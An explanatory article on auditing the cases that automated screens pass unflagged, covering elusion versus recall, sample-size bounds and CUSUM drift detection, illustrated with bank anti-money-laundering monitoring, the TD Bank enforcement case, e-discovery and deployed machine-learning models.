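# Below-the-line testing and random audits of cases that automated screening let through

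## What automated screening leaves unseen, and how it is checked

An *automated screen* is software that sends some cases to a person for review and pays, passes or closes the rest without one. Banks screen payments for signs of money laundering, health insurers screen claims, tax authorities screen returns, and law firms screen millions of documents before handing the relevant ones to an opponent. An investigator who opens a harmless case soon sees that it is harmless, but often nobody notices when the software passes a case it should have stopped. In below-the-line testing and random audits, people look for these missed cases by reviewing a sample of what the software let through.

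### One million payments

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments in a month. Its software scores each payment against a set of rules and flags the 10,000 whose scores exceed a threshold. Investigators review all 10,000 and conclude that 2,000 are suspicious and 8,000 are false alarms. In the United States, those 2,000 would lead to *suspicious activity reports* (SARs), which a bank must file with the Treasury when it detects possible crime. The bank knows the amounts, dates, parties and scores of the remaining 990,000 payments, but it does not know how many are suspicious because no one has investigated them.

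Those 990,000 payments are the *unflagged pool*, which litigators call the null set. A suspicious payment in the pool is a *silent miss* until something, such as a police inquiry or a victim's complaint, brings it to light. The *elusion rate* is the share of the unflagged pool that the screen should have flagged. *Recall* is the share of all cases deserving a flag that received one.

The two rates have different denominators, and when bad cases are rare they can give very different impressions. Say that 990 of the unflagged payments are suspicious. The elusion rate is then 990 out of 990,000, or 0.1%, and a manager could truthfully report that 99.9% of what the software passed was fine. But the bank had 2,990 suspicious payments in all and flagged 2,000 of them, so recall is 67%. A third of the suspicious payments went through. With the 2,000 correct flags held fixed, recall falls quickly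 as the elusion rate rises:

| Elusion rate | Silent misses among 990,000 payments | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 67% |
| 0.5% | 4,950 | 29% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 17% |

Where relevant cases are common, the same elusion rates do little harm. If a search through 1,000,000 documents finds 300,000 relevant ones and leaves 690,000 documents behind, an elusion rate of 0.5% means 3,450 missed documents and a recall of about 99%. To interpret an elusion rate, a reader therefore also needs to know how many documents were left behind and how many relevant ones were found.

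*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) makes the same point with a slightly different quantity, missed cases as a share of the whole stream. If 1% of all cases are relevant and an audit shows that missed cases make up no more than 0.5% of the stream, the audit guarantees only that recall is at least 50%. For the bank, up to 5,000 of the 10,000 suspicious payments could be missed.

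### Why the usual performance figures do not help

Organisations that run automated screens track their performance. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the territory's banking regulator, reviewed how banks monitor transactions and published its observations in *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). The banks generally tracked the number of alerts, the number of cases that warranted further investigation, the false positive rate and the share of alerts that led to a report to the authorities. Oversight committees received these figures every quarter.

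Such figures are useful for running a department. In the example, they would show 10,000 alerts, all investigated, of which 20% were correct. But these figures cover only the flagged payments, and they would be the same whether the other 990,000 payments included no suspicious ones or 50,000.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that an organisation can't compute a useful upper limit on the number of misses without reviewing some unflagged cases. They compare two banks with identical payments, flags and verdicts on the flagged payments. Every unflagged payment is innocent at the first bank and suspicious at the second. A method that uses only the verdicts and what the banks know about unflagged payments without reviewing them has the same inputs at both banks, so it must produce the same limit. To hold at the second bank, that limit must be as large as the entire unflagged pool, which makes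 it worthless at the first.

A bank can avoid this result by assuming something about the cases it has not reviewed, for instance that suspicious payments become steadily rarer as scores fall. That assumption may well be sensible, but the bank can test it only by reviewing some unflagged payments.

The usual figures can improve even when the screen gets worse. Suppose the bank raises its threshold, and alerts fall from 10,000 to 5,000, of which 1,500 are truly suspicious. The share of alerts that prove right rises from 20% to 30%, and investigators have half as many alerts to review, but 500 more suspicious payments go through each month.

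In that case the bank at least made a decision that somebody could question. *Drift*, a change over time in the cases or the screen that makes the screen miss more, is harder to spot. Launderers may adopt a method that the rules do not cover, or a data feed may stop supplying a field that a rule depends on. If silent misses rise from 990 to 4,950 a month while the screen still catches 2,000 payments, recall drops from 67% to 29%, but none of the quarterly figures change.

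### Choosing which unflagged cases to review

Somebody therefore has to open some of the 990,000 payments, and what the bank can conclude depends on how it picks them.

Banks commonly start with *below-the-line testing*, which means reviewing a sample of cases that fell just short of an alert threshold to see whether the threshold is too high. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) describes the procedure in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), which concerns U.S. Bank. Staff sampled cases immediately below the thresholds, which nobody would ordinarily have investigated, and investigators reviewed them. *Above-the-line testing* means reviewing alerts just over the threshold to see whether the bank could raise it without losing real cases. HKMA lists the two together as a method of tuning thresholds. Sardine, a vendor of fraud-detection software, points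 out that above-the-line testing covers only what a rule caught, so it cannot reveal the cases the rule missed.

Suppose 5,000 payments lie in a narrow band below the bank's threshold. Investigators review a random sample of 200 and find 10 suspicious. That is 5%, so the band probably holds about 250 suspicious payments. The bank can now decide whether to lower the threshold to include the band, knowing that this would generate about 20 alerts for each additional suspicious payment found, compared with five at present.

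The 5% rate from the band just below the line cannot be extended to the rest of the pool. Applied to all 990,000 payments, it would imply 49,500 misses, which is far too many if the scoring works at all, since suspicious payments ought to cluster near the line. A clean band suggests that the threshold is in the right place for the patterns the rules were written to find, but it does not show that the rest of the pool is clean. A payment that fits none of the rules scores close to zero, so below-the-line testing will never reach it.

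In a *random audit*, the bank draws payments by chance from the whole unflagged pool, each equally likely to be chosen. The share of suspicious payments in the sample is an estimate of the elusion rate, which is the share in the whole pool. The bank can apply that estimate to all 990,000 unflagged payments to estimate how many suspicious ones it missed. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois endorsed this method in a dispute over drug prices, in its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018). The court reasoned that any keyword search will miss some relevant documents, and it called the number missed a "known unknown". A random sample of the null set, the documents the search did not return, can reveal that number.

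Random audits are expensive because estimating a low elusion rate precisely takes a large sample. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 payments contains one miss on average and quite often none.

A larger sample does not correct for reviewers' mistakes. The projection depends on *reviewer sensitivity*, the share of real misses in a sample that the reviewer recognises. If the bank's reviewers recognise only 60% of the suspicious payments they check, a true elusion rate of 0.1% will appear to be 0.06%. The bank will then estimate 594 misses when there are 990, and a recall of 77% when the true figure is 67%. Having the same people review ten times as many payments would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari assume error-free reviewers for their main results. They extend one of their guarantees to reviewers who make mistakes, provided the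 organisation knows a minimum for the reviewers' sensitivity, which few organisations are likely to know.

Suspicious payments can also be missed after the screen flags them. Investigators dismissed 8,000 of the bank's 10,000 alerts. If they were wrong about 5% of those, they missed another 400 suspicious payments, which a sample of the unflagged pool cannot find because the screen had flagged them. The true total would then be 3,390 suspicious payments. The screen flagged 2,400 of them (71%), but only 2,000 (59%) led to a report.

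This gap can be large. Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave tested a document search of this kind in a working paper of June 2026. According to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, the collection held 45,004 documents, and a team of 24 reviewers worked with software that learns from their decisions. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a post from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, quotes the results. A sample of the documents that the software had set aside contained nothing relevant, which implied a recall of 100%. An expert then reviewed a random sample of the entire collection, without knowing how the process had treated each document, and estimated recall at 64%. Keeling and colleagues attribute the difference to relevant documents that the software showed to reviewers, who marked them as irrelevant.

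The remaining approach is a *targeted sample*, which consists of cases that somebody picked because something suggested an error, such as a customer's name in a police inquiry or a branch with strangely few alerts. If the bank reviews 500 such payments and finds 100 suspicious, a random audit would need about 100,000 payments to find as many at an elusion rate of 0.1%. But the 20% hit rate reflects how the bank chose the payments, so it should not be extrapolated to the whole pool. The bank knows that screening missed at least 100 suspicious payments, but not whether the total is 200 or 20,000.

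### Measuring misses and catching them

Below-the-line testing and random audits have two purposes that are easily confused. One is to measure how much automated screening misses, and the other is to catch individual misses while someone can still act on them.

At an elusion rate of 0.1%, a random audit of 2,000 payments will on average find two suspicious payments and leave the other 988 undetected. The audit may tell the bank something valuable about its screen, but it is close to useless for catching what the screen missed. A targeted sample can catch many of the missed payments without showing the bank how many there are in total. An organisation that treats the number of errors its audits corrected as evidence that the screen is sound has confused correcting errors with measuring the screen.

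An audit can also lead to changes in the screening itself. In the Illinois case, the plaintiffs proposed that the defendant hand over any relevant documents found in the random sample, and that the parties then discuss whether to change the search terms. The second step could be far more useful than the first, because a better search term can retrieve documents outside the sample.

Once an organisation has used the misses in a sample to repair its screen, it can no longer use that sample to measure how well the repaired screen works. Suppose an audit turns up five suspicious payments with a common pattern, and the bank writes a rule to flag that pattern. If the bank rechecks the same sample, the rule will catch all five, but this is no evidence about the rest of the pool. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require the organisation to settle on a screen before it examines the audit results,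 and to draw a fresh sample after any change those results prompt.

HKMA found that banks reviewed their monitoring systems every 12 to 24 months. Some also had policies for an extra review after an event such as a surge in alerts, a new product or a new laundering method. A screen that begins to fail just after a scheduled review could go on failing for a year or two. A surge in alerts is a poor warning of this failure, because a screen that misses more cases may well produce fewer alerts.

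One Hong Kong bank had a check that could work faster. Its machine-learning model scored each alert and closed the low-risk ones, staff checked a sample of the closed alerts, and the bank tracked the percentage that the model had closed wrongly. Because that figure came from cases the software had passed over, it could reveal drift in the model. However, it covered only payments that had triggered an alert and excluded the far larger number that never did.

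When nobody notices in time, the remaining option is a *look-back*, a review of old cases to find what the organisation missed, often ordered by a regulator. According to FinCEN, one look-back led U.S. Bank to file more than 2,000 SARs late. Late reports still reach the authorities, but the money may have been moved long before.

Practice varies widely between fields. Banks test cases near their thresholds. Health insurers have to check *auto-adjudicated claims*, which software paid or denied without a person reading them. Tax authorities audit some returns at random, and cervical-screening laboratories re-read some of the smears that a first reader passed as negative. In litigation, a court may order a sample of the null set, the documents that the search did not select, as in Deal Genius v. O2COOL (available on FindLaw). Language models that close alerts or sort records now also create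 pools of unflagged cases.

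## How many cases must be sampled to find misses or notice drift

Anyone running a random audit must decide how many unflagged cases to review. A single batch can put an upper limit on the number of misses in the pool, and repeated batches can reveal drift.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the bank draws 300 unflagged payments at random and finds nothing suspicious. If the elusion rate is p, each payment drawn is innocent with probability 1 − p, and all n payments in a sample are innocent with probability (1 − p)^n. At an elusion rate of 2%, a clean sample of 300 would occur about 0.2% of the time. At 0.5%, it would occur more than a fifth of the time, so the bank can't exclude that rate.

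The usual cut-off is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the highest elusion rate that a clean sample leaves open:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true miss rate were above about 3/n, fewer than one in twenty random samples of n cases would contain no misses. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

If all 300 sampled payments are clean, the limit is 0.99%. A pool of 1,000,000 payments (the earlier 990,000, rounded up) could then contain up to about 9,900 misses. The screen caught 2,000 suspicious payments, so its recall could be as low as 2,000 out of 11,900, or 17%. A manager who reports that staff reviewed 300 payments and found no errors has given the board almost no information about recall.

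To show recall of at least 90%, the bank has to establish that screening missed no more than 222 suspicious payments, an elusion rate of 0.022%. To do that, it would need to sample about 13,500 of the payments that screening let through and find none of them suspicious.

| Payments reviewed, all clean | Misses the pool could still hold | Lowest recall still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9,900 | 17% |
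| 1,000 | 3,000 | 40% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 67% |
| 13,500 | 222 | 90% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 95% |

A good screen can easily fail this test. If true recall is 95%, the pool holds about 105 misses, and a sample of 13,500 has only a 24% chance of containing none of them. To pass reliably, a bank needs a larger sample and a rule that allows a few misses.

Finding even one miss in the sample considerably raises the upper limit on the total number of misses. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, an auditor reads 300 of the 70,000 sentences that a filter excluded. The auditor can be 97.5% confident that the filter missed at most 853 relevant sentences after finding none, 1,287 after finding one and 1,668 after finding two. If the bank can count on reviewers to recognise only 60% of the misses they open, it has to divide its limit on the elusion rate by 0.6.

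The bank's investigators review every alert, but where nobody checks all the flagged cases, the auditor needs a second sample, drawn from those cases, to put a lower limit on recall. In the same example, the filter flagged 30,000 sentences. The auditor reads 500 of them and finds 100 relevant, which implies that at least 4,983 of the flagged sentences are relevant. With at most 853 misses, recall is at least 85%, with 95% confidence that both limits hold.

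### The least an audit can cost

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari showed that verdicts on flagged cases put no useful limit on the number of misses. They also proved how many unflagged cases an auditor has to review, which bears on whether a bank facing 13,500 reviews could get the same assurance from fewer by choosing payments more cleverly.

To rule out m or more misses in a pool of N cases, an auditor has to open on the order of N/m unflagged cases. This holds even if the auditor also reads every flagged case and uses the verdicts so far to choose each new case and to decide when to stop.

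The proof compares two audits of a pool of N cases. In the first, the pool contains no misses. The auditor opens T cases, finds them all innocent and certifies that the pool holds fewer than m misses. In the second, the pool contains m misses placed at random. Each case opened in the first audit is now a miss with probability m/N, so the chance that the auditor hits any of them is at most T × m/N. An auditor who hits none sees the same verdicts as before, makes the same choices and issues the same certificate, which is now false. To keep false certificates rare, the auditor needs T × m/N to be near 1 or above, so T must be at least comparable to N/m.

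In the exact version, the auditor may issue a false certificate with probability at most δ and must certify a clean pool with probability at least 1 − β. The auditor must then open, on average, at least (1 − β − δ) × N/m unflagged cases in a clean pool. Choosing cases adaptively does not lower this bound, because every verdict in a clean pool is the same and the auditor learns nothing about where to look next.

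For the bank, N is 1,000,000 and m is 223. With β and δ both at 5%, any audit must average at least about 4,000 reviews, while simple random sampling needs between 13,000 and 14,000. A better design could therefore reduce the number of reviews by at most about 70%, and perhaps much less. The bank can do better only by assuming something about where the misses are, and its certificate then depends on that assumption being right.

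The 3/n limit and the N/m result hold only if the bank fixes both the screen and the audit rule before anyone sees a verdict. The rule may contain adaptive steps, such as "if the first 5,000 payments contain a miss, draw another 10,000", as long as the bank has worked out the error rate of the whole procedure. The bank may not add draws outside the rule after seeing verdicts. Suppose it blames a miss on bad luck and redraws, taking up to three samples and reporting the first clean one. A screen that just fails the standard would then pass 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a single draw.

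A bank that is choosing between thresholds must sample 299 cases and find no misses to show with 95% confidence that one threshold's elusion rate is below 1%. To have 95% confidence in the results for ten thresholds together, it needs 528 cases with no misses for each. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a procedure that needs fewer cases when the target is set in advance. The bank first tests the threshold that produces the most alerts, at the usual 5% level. If that threshold passes, the bank tests the next higher one, continues until one fails, and then adopts the last that passed. Raising the threshold can only add misses, so the overall risk of adopting a threshold that exceeds the target stays at 5%.

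### Reviewing the likelier cases more heavily

Banks usually have some idea where misses are likely. In *stratified sampling*, the bank divides the unflagged pool into groups, or strata, such as by score or customer type. It draws a random sample from each stratum, estimates the number of misses there and adds up the estimates. This lets it review risky strata more heavily without distorting the estimated total.

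Suppose the pool contains 1,000 misses, with 800 among the 50,000 payments closest to the threshold and 200 scattered over the other 950,000. A simple random sample of 1,000 payments contains one miss on average, and the standard error of the resulting estimate is about 1,000 misses, as large as the true total. If the bank instead reviews 300 payments near the threshold and 700 from the rest, it finds about five misses on average and the standard error falls to about 630. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 950,000 low-scoring payments, where each miss found adds nearly 1,400 to the estimate.

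Stratification can weaken the guarantee, though. If all 1,000 sampled payments are clean, the upper limit on misses in the pool is 3,000 with the simple sample but about 5,600 with the stratified one. The stratified limit is the sum of the limits for the two strata, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari propose, with the 5% risk of error split evenly between them. It is higher because the bank has moved reviews away from the part of the pool where most of the payments are. Stratification improves the bank's estimate if its hunch about the misses is right, but the limit has to hold even if the hunch is wrong.

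A bank can also give each payment its own chance of selection. It might select high-risk payments with a probability of 1 in 100 and the rest with a probability of 1 in 2,000, then count each miss in the first group as 100 misses and each miss in the second as 2,000. On average this gives the right total, provided that the bank knows every probability and none of them is zero. A targeted sample meets neither condition, because nobody knows what chance each case had of attracting suspicion. The weighted estimate is unstable, since a single miss among the low-risk payments adds 2,000 to it.

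Marsigli (2026), in the Amazon paper *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combines stratifying and weighting. The paper addresses classifiers with very low error rates, where the operator has to request all the reviews in one batch. Marsigli proves that under mild conditions the combined estimate is right on average and has a smaller mean squared error than either method alone. The risk scores can be rough, but the gains may shrink if they are badly wrong, as they could be for an entirely new laundering method.

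### How long a rise goes unnoticed

The bank has to keep sampling to notice drift. A smaller bank, for example, might pass 100,000 payments a month unflagged and review 500 of them at random. If its elusion rate has long been 0.2%, the monthly sample contains one miss on average. The bank treats four or more misses in a monthly sample as an alarm. While the rate stays at 0.2%, chance alone causes a false alarm in 1.9% of months, or about once every 53 months.

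Now suppose launderers find a gap in the rules and the elusion rate triples to 0.6%. Each monthly sample then contains three misses on average, with a 35% chance of four or more, so the bank takes about 2.8 months on average to detect the rise. At 0.6%, 600 suspicious payments go through each month, so about 1,700 pass before the alarm, some 1,130 more than at the old rate. The bank's samples include eight or nine of those 1,700 payments.

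The wait for an alarm can be much longer than the average. In about 7% of cases, six months go by without one, by which time the bank has missed 3,600 suspicious payments. A smaller rise in the elusion rate can also let more suspicious payments through before the alarm than a large one. If the rate rises only to 0.3%, the alarm takes about 15 months on average, and about 1,500 additional suspicious payments pass in that time, compared with 1,130 for the larger rise.

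Lowering the alarm threshold to three misses would mean detecting a rise to 0.6% sooner, after 1.7 months on average, but false alarms would come about once a year. Reviewing 2,000 payments a month, with the threshold at ten misses, would cut the average wait to 1.3 months and false alarms to about one in ten years, at four times the cost.

The bank can detect a rise in the elusion rate somewhat better with the same 500 monthly reviews if it considers results from several months together. Under the four-miss rule, three misses in each of three successive months don't trigger an alarm, even though a month with three misses is 3.7 times as likely at an elusion rate of 0.6% as at 0.2%, and three such months in a row are about 50 times as likely.

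A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from 1954, carries this evidence forward from month to month. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) defines the exact version, in which the user adds up the logarithms of these likelihood ratios and resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative. Bank staff could run another version by hand almost as easily as the four-miss rule. Each month they add the number of misses to a running score and subtract two, since a month with two misses is about equally likely at either rate. If the score is negative, they set it to zero. Without that reset, a few good years would leave the score so far below zero that it could hide a later decline.

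The table compares the two kinds of rule for a rise from 0.2% to 0.6%. The CUSUM figures assume a score of zero when the rise begins.

| Alarm when | False alarm about once in | Average wait after the rise | Suspicious payments passed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month has 4 or more misses | 53 months | 2.8 months | 1,700 |
| CUSUM score reaches 3 | 153 months | 3.4 months | 2,040 |
| A month has 5 or more misses | 277 months | 5.4 months | 3,260 |
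| CUSUM score reaches 4 | 545 months | 4.4 months | 2,620 |

A CUSUM alarm at a score of 4 gives half as many false alarms as the five-miss rule and shortens the wait by a month. The chart is also hard to improve on. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026), a paper on testing quantum systems, restates a 1971 result that gives a minimum worst-case delay for any method with a given rate of false alarms. CUSUM gets closer to that minimum as false alarms become rarer. The result assumes that the user knows the rates before and after the change, which a bank can only guess.

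Even after the miss rate has tripled, 500 reviews a month find about three misses, and a better chart does not raise that number. To notice the increase much sooner, the bank has to review more payments or find another source of information.

### Detecting a model's decline from few labels

Machine-learning researchers have worked on the same problem for deployed models. A model's operator sees its inputs for free but has to pay someone to label a case with the right answer.

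Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, studies how fast an operator can detect a rise in a model's error rate when the budget covers labels for only 1%, 0.5% or 0.2% of cases in normal operation. If the operator decides when to buy labels purely from earlier labels, the worst-case delay is, to a first approximation, at least

(log A) / h + 1 / b

cases. Here A sets how rare false alarms must be, h measures how much evidence of the rise one labelled case carries on average, and b is the share of cases labelled. The first term is the time to gather evidence even if the operator labels everything. The second is time spent waiting for a label. With one label per 100 cases, a change that comes just after a label stays invisible for the next 99.

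Cao avoids most of the waiting by monitoring the inputs. When a block of inputs looks different from the model's usual ones, the operator labels every case until the inputs look normal again. Only the labels can trigger an alarm, because a change in inputs may be harmless.

Cao tested this on two models trained on Californian census data, one predicting income and the other travel time, by applying them to places where they made more errors. With labels for 1% of cases, the input-triggered method detected the increase in errors after 838 to 2,030 cases on average. The fastest of three methods that relied on labels alone took 3.4 to 4.6 times as long. With labels for 0.2% of cases, the input-triggered method was hardly slower, but the fastest label-only method took 12 to 19 times as long as it did.

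The method fails when errors rise and the inputs stay the same. In the hardest such test, with the travel-time model and labels for 0.2% of cases, it failed to detect the decline within 200,000 cases in all 500 runs. A method using labels alone missed it in 2 runs, and a combination of the two missed it in 49. A launderer who makes payments look ordinary would cause this kind of decline. Harmless changes in the inputs can also lead the method to request many labels. The income model made fewer errors in Washington, DC, than in California (14.9% against 17.1%), but because the inputs looked different, the method requested labels for more than 99% of cases.

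The waiting term hardly matters for the bank, because it reviews one payment in 200, and 200 payments pass in an hour or two. Its delay comes from gathering evidence slowly, at 500 reviews a month. But it could still review intensively once something looks wrong, using its own samples as the trigger. Suppose it immediately reviews another 2,000 payments after any month with three or more misses, and raises an alarm if those payments contain nine or more misses. At the old elusion rate, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 580 months. After a rise to 0.6%, the average wait for an alarm is about two months, shorter than for any rule in the table. The extra reviews average only 160 a month in normal times, though the bank needs investigators who can drop other work to do them.

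*Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) develops a CUSUM procedure for choosing between checks of different cost and quality, with a cap on how often each is used before a change occurs. A bank could use it to choose between a quick look by a junior analyst and a full investigation.

Other research uses a second model to supply provisional labels. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) take one case with a true label and 15 without at each step. The second model labels all 16. The operator estimates the error rate from the 15 provisional labels, then corrects it by the difference between the true and provisional labels on the case that has both. The correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor.

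Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on an image classifier, adding more and more noise. The average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor with no true labels never raised one. In a second test, a language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor using only true labels at about step 530. The alarm came earlier with a stronger second model, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small open model.

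These gains are modest, with the delay after the limit was crossed only 12% to 20% shorter, and the image test allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%. The method also tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so it is a poor fit for a screen with a long good record. If a bank's elusion rate had been 0.2% for four years and then rose to 0.6%, the average would take another 16 months to reach 0.3%, even if the bank knew about every miss.

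Monitors that work without true labels reduce labeling further, but the evidence for them is mixed. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, estimate a model's accuracy without labels by tracking how its inputs gradually shift. They request labels only when the estimate becomes too uncertain, and report better estimates than earlier methods under gradual change. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), by contrast, a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 with no reliable signal from the label-free monitors. One raised occasional alerts unrelated to the size of the drift, and another raised none.

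In the same simulation, a detector that received true labels without delay raised an alarm soon after the decline began. When labels were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for outcomes in mental health, it raised none before the simulation ended. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also warns that labels for deployed health models are often late, expensive or missing. A random audit shortens this delay because reviewers judge the sampled cases without waiting for a police inquiry or a diagnosis. Their judgments are somewhat less accurate, since a reviewer may not be able to tell from the file what later events would reveal.

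Frequent retraining can also prevent a monitor from detecting a decline. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) describes classifiers that adapt continuously and recover before a cumulative monitor has enough evidence of the decline. If a bank retrains its screen every few weeks, a CUSUM chart could miss a series of short lapses. The payments missed during each lapse would remain in the unflagged pool after the screen recovered.

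## How banks test just below their money-laundering thresholds

Below-the-line testing starts where misses are likeliest, and it gives the bank an obvious remedy, which is to lower the threshold.

A bank's monitoring software checks payments against *scenarios*, rules that each describe one suspicious pattern. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had about 40. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes one that produced an alert when a personal account received at least two transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days. If a customer receives $9,900 in a week, the total is below the $10,000 threshold, so the scenario produces no alert and nobody looks at the account.

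### The test step by step

Staff first choose a scenario and a customer segment. Weekly receipts of $9,500 might be odd for a pensioner and routine for a landlord, so a sample that mixes the two is hard to interpret. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, TD Bank did not segment its business customers and applied the same dollar thresholds to a Fortune 500 company as to a sole trader.

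They then set the band of values below the threshold to test. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* describes subtracting a statistically derived amount from the current threshold. In *Optimizing your AML program with above-the-line/below-the-line testing*, Luttrell (2023) gives the example of a scenario for wires of $50,000 or more, which a bank might test from $40,000. Many scenarios have several conditions, and a case can fall just short of any of them. Under TD's rule, a single transfer of $12,000 produced no alert, nor did two transfers of $6,000 eight business days apart. A bank that varies only the dollar amount doesn't test the conditions on the number of transfers and the time between them.

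To draw the sample, staff rerun past payments with the lower threshold and list the cases that would have produced an alert. They should remove any that triggered another scenario, since investigators have already seen those, and then pick at random from the rest.

Investigators review each sampled case as if it had produced an alert, using the same records and standard of suspicion. Ideally they don't know which cases come from the test. Each suspicious case they find supports lowering the threshold, which would produce more alerts and require more staff to review them. Deloitte therefore recommends an objective process that keeps the wish to limit costs from influencing their judgement. *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (BankersOnline, 2019) reports that US authorities have penalised institutions that let staffing levels drive test results.

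The bank then counts the cases that merit a suspicious activity report. US banks must report transactions of at least $5,000 that they know, suspect or have reason to suspect are suspicious, for example because they have no apparent lawful purpose. This standard leaves room for judgement, and the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, says some institutions file "defensive" reports to avoid regulatory trouble. A bank that files defensively would count more misses in a given sample than one that files only on stronger grounds.

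Finally, the bank decides whether to move the threshold. It records its reasons, the sample and the investigators' findings, because an examiner may ask years later why the threshold is $10,000 and not $8,000.

### Four hundred cases from the band

Suppose a bank uses the $10,000 transfer scenario and tests the band from $8,000 up to the threshold. Over the past year, 4,000 cases fell in the band. The bank draws 400 at random, and investigators find 12 that merit a SAR. At that 3% rate, the band probably held about 120 suspicious cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60 to 210.

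The bank must now report the 12, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts. About 108 others probably remain among the 3,600 cases that nobody opened. Lowering the threshold would catch similar cases in future, but the bank would have to review the unopened cases to find the past ones.

Lowering the threshold to $8,000 would add about 4,000 alerts a year, or 33 for each additional suspicious case. A smaller reduction may find more suspicious cases per alert. Suppose 10 of the 12 suspicious cases came from the 150 sampled cases of $9,000 or more, and 2 from the 250 below that. Then about 100 of the 1,500 cases in the upper half of the band would be suspicious, compared with about 20 of the 2,500 in the lower half.

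In above-the-line testing, the bank can usually rely on existing records, because investigators have already reviewed the alerts. Suppose 1,000 alerts last year fell between $10,000 and $11,000, and 80 of them led to SARs. Raising the threshold to $11,000 would save 1,000 reviews a year, but the bank would miss about 80 SARs.

| New threshold | Change in reviews per year | Change in suspicious cases found | Reviews per suspicious case gained or lost |
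|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | +4,000 | about +120 (60 to 210) | 33 |
| $9,000 | +1,500 | about +100 (50 to 180) | 15 |
| $11,000 | −1,000 | about −80 | 12.5 |

On these figures, a threshold of $9,000 looks sensible. If a review costs $50, lowering the threshold to $9,000 costs about $750 for each suspicious case found. Lowering it further to $8,000 would cost about $6,250 for each additional case. Whether that is too much depends on the cost of a missed case. Deloitte considers this the hardest quantity to estimate, because there is no schedule of fines for misses. According to Luttrell, US regulators also don't specify an acceptable rate of false alarms. Banks therefore set their own cut-offs, through a process that Deloitte describes as usually "rather subjective and informal".

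A manager with a fixed budget also has more reason to run above-the-line tests, which use work the bank has already paid for and may save money, than below-the-line tests, which cost money and may lead to more alerts. TD Bank's managers consistently favoured savings. The Justice Department found that almost all of the few changes they made to scenarios reduced alerts, and that they removed at least nine scenarios between 2014 and 2023. FinCEN found that the bank's early threshold reviews concentrated on reducing false alarms. A 2017 report on the bank's models recommended also paying attention to "capturing true positives".

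### What lies further down

The sample excluded cases below $8,000, so the 12 suspicious cases don't show what happens there. Sardine warns that sophisticated criminals probe for thresholds and size their payments just under a round number. Launderers have good reason to go much lower, because below-the-line testing can catch someone who keeps to $9,900 a week but not someone who keeps to $4,000.

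TD Bank monitored Zelle payments with a scenario that Zelle customers could hardly trigger. The bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in 2017, and customers moved more than $75 billion through it between 2017 and 2023. In 2020 the bank added Zelle payments to the $10,000 scenario, which it had designed for wires. Zelle customers could move at most $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days, and the Justice Department concluded that the scenario covered activity that "effectively could not occur through Zelle". Testing from $8,000 would have added only customers who used most of their monthly allowance within a week.

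A launderer can also spread money across scenarios. Someone who receives $7,000 by transfer, deposits $7,000 in cash and pays in $7,000 of checks in the same week may be well under three separate thresholds. A test of any one scenario would count only $7,000 and leave the case out of the band.

FinCEN describes a TD customer, supposedly a heating and air-conditioning company, that moved more than $3.5 million in nine months through checks, withdrawals, bank transfers and over 1,000 payments on services such as Zelle. The company had told TD that its annual revenue was at most $500,000. Comparing that figure with the money moving through the account would have exposed the problem, but TD had no scenario for unusual changes in a customer's behaviour. TD reported the company only after law enforcement contacted the bank.

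### The payments TD Bank never screened

A bank can run a below-the-line test only on transactions covered by a monitoring scenario, and most of TD Bank's were not. In October 2024 the bank and its US parent admitted in plea agreements with the Justice Department that their software did not screen domestic ACH payments (the electronic transfers that carry most US wages and bills), most checks or transfers between accounts at the bank. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value went unscreened, or 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion. Most of that money was presumably legitimate, and the Justice Department describes a mix of lower and higher risk. But the bank had no alerts, thresholds or near misses for these transactions from which to judge how many were suspicious.

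TD had also largely abandoned threshold testing. In February 2018, after U.S. Bank had settled a case that partly concerned its decision to end such tests, a TD executive told an oversight committee that TD did "a lot of analysis and work below each threshold". But TD had effectively stopped by then, citing competing priorities and limited resources. From 2018 through 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

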